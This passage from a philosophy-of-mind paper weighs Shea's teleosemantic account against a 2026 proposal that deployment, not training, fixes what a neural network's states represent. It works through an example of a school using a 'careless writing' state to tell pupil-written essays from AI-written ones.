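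Shea's design clause already overlaps in part with Hurshman's argument. Design in Shea's sense can include using something that already exists, as with the glow worm used as a switch. As long as the whole system has a task function, nobody needs to have intentions about its components. Hurshman's argument therefore doesn't undermine this part of Shea's theory.

Shea's account differs from the 2026 proposal mainly in also requiring robustness. A chatbot used to predict lottery numbers has a deployment function that it almost never performs, but it has no task function on Shea's account because it doesn't produce correct predictions robustly. Shea also treats design as just one source of function, whereas the 2026 proposal gives deployment priority over training in determining what an AI system's states represent.

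Suppose engineers train a model to predict text, and one of its states occurs whenever a passage is carelessly written, which helps the model predict misspellings. A school then uses the state to identify essays that pupils wrote themselves, because AI-written essays are usually tidier. Of 100 essays, pupils wrote 50 and AI wrote the other 50. The state occurs for 40 of the pupils' essays and 5 of the AI-written ones, so the school classifies 40 + 45 = 85 essays correctly.

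If the model's training determines the state's content, the state represents that the passage is carelessly written, and it is correct all 45 times. If the school's use determines the content, the state could represent that a pupil wrote the essay, and it would then be wrong 5 times. The evidential test supports pupil authorship as the content for the school's task, because the state already matches careless writing perfectly, while a perfect match with authorship would raise the number of correct classifications from 85 to 100.

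However, the definition of deployment functions doesn't by itself determine which of these contents the state has. We could say that the state contributes by carrying information about authorship, or by carrying information about careless writing, which happens to be a sign of authorship. To exclude the second, we would need something like Shea's rule that the explanation should be unmediated. The proposal would therefore work better as an addition to Shea's method than as a full replacement.

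### What the proposal gains and costs

The main argument for deployment functions is that they suit the aims of researchers who study networks' internal workings. According to the abstract, these researchers usually want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve us better. They therefore care about how well a model does what we use it for now, even if training stabilized something else. The school wants to know who wrote an essay, not whether the model's state still performs its original function. The proposal also makes copied and edited networks easier to handle, because it doesn't matter whether functions pass from one network to another.

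But training history can be useful for the purposes the abstract mentions. The school's system will misjudge careful pupils and AI-written essays with deliberate misspellings. We can predict both mistakes if we know that the state originally helped the model deal with careless writing. If we know only what the school wants, we can recognise the mistakes but not explain them.

The proposal also makes content depend on human intentions. The state in our example could acquire new content on the day the school adopts the model, even though nothing inside the model has changed. If another school used the same state to find pupils who needed help with spelling, the state could have two contents at once. This isn't absurd, since a stone can be a doorstop in one house and a paperweight in another. But the content is then derived, like the meaning of a classifier's label. Deployment functions therefore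 can't settle the grounding debate, which concerns whether a language model's states are about the world independently of its users.

The fifth charge is right that training affects a network's present behaviour only through the weights it produced. Someone who knew the weights and the input could, in principle, predict every output without knowing where the weights came from. But that person couldn't tell from the weights alone which outputs were mistakes, or why the network had the states it did. If people still use a network for what engineers trained it to do, Shea's account can explain both by referring to its training. If they use it for something else, its training still explains why it has those states, but whether an output is a success for its users depends on what they want from it.
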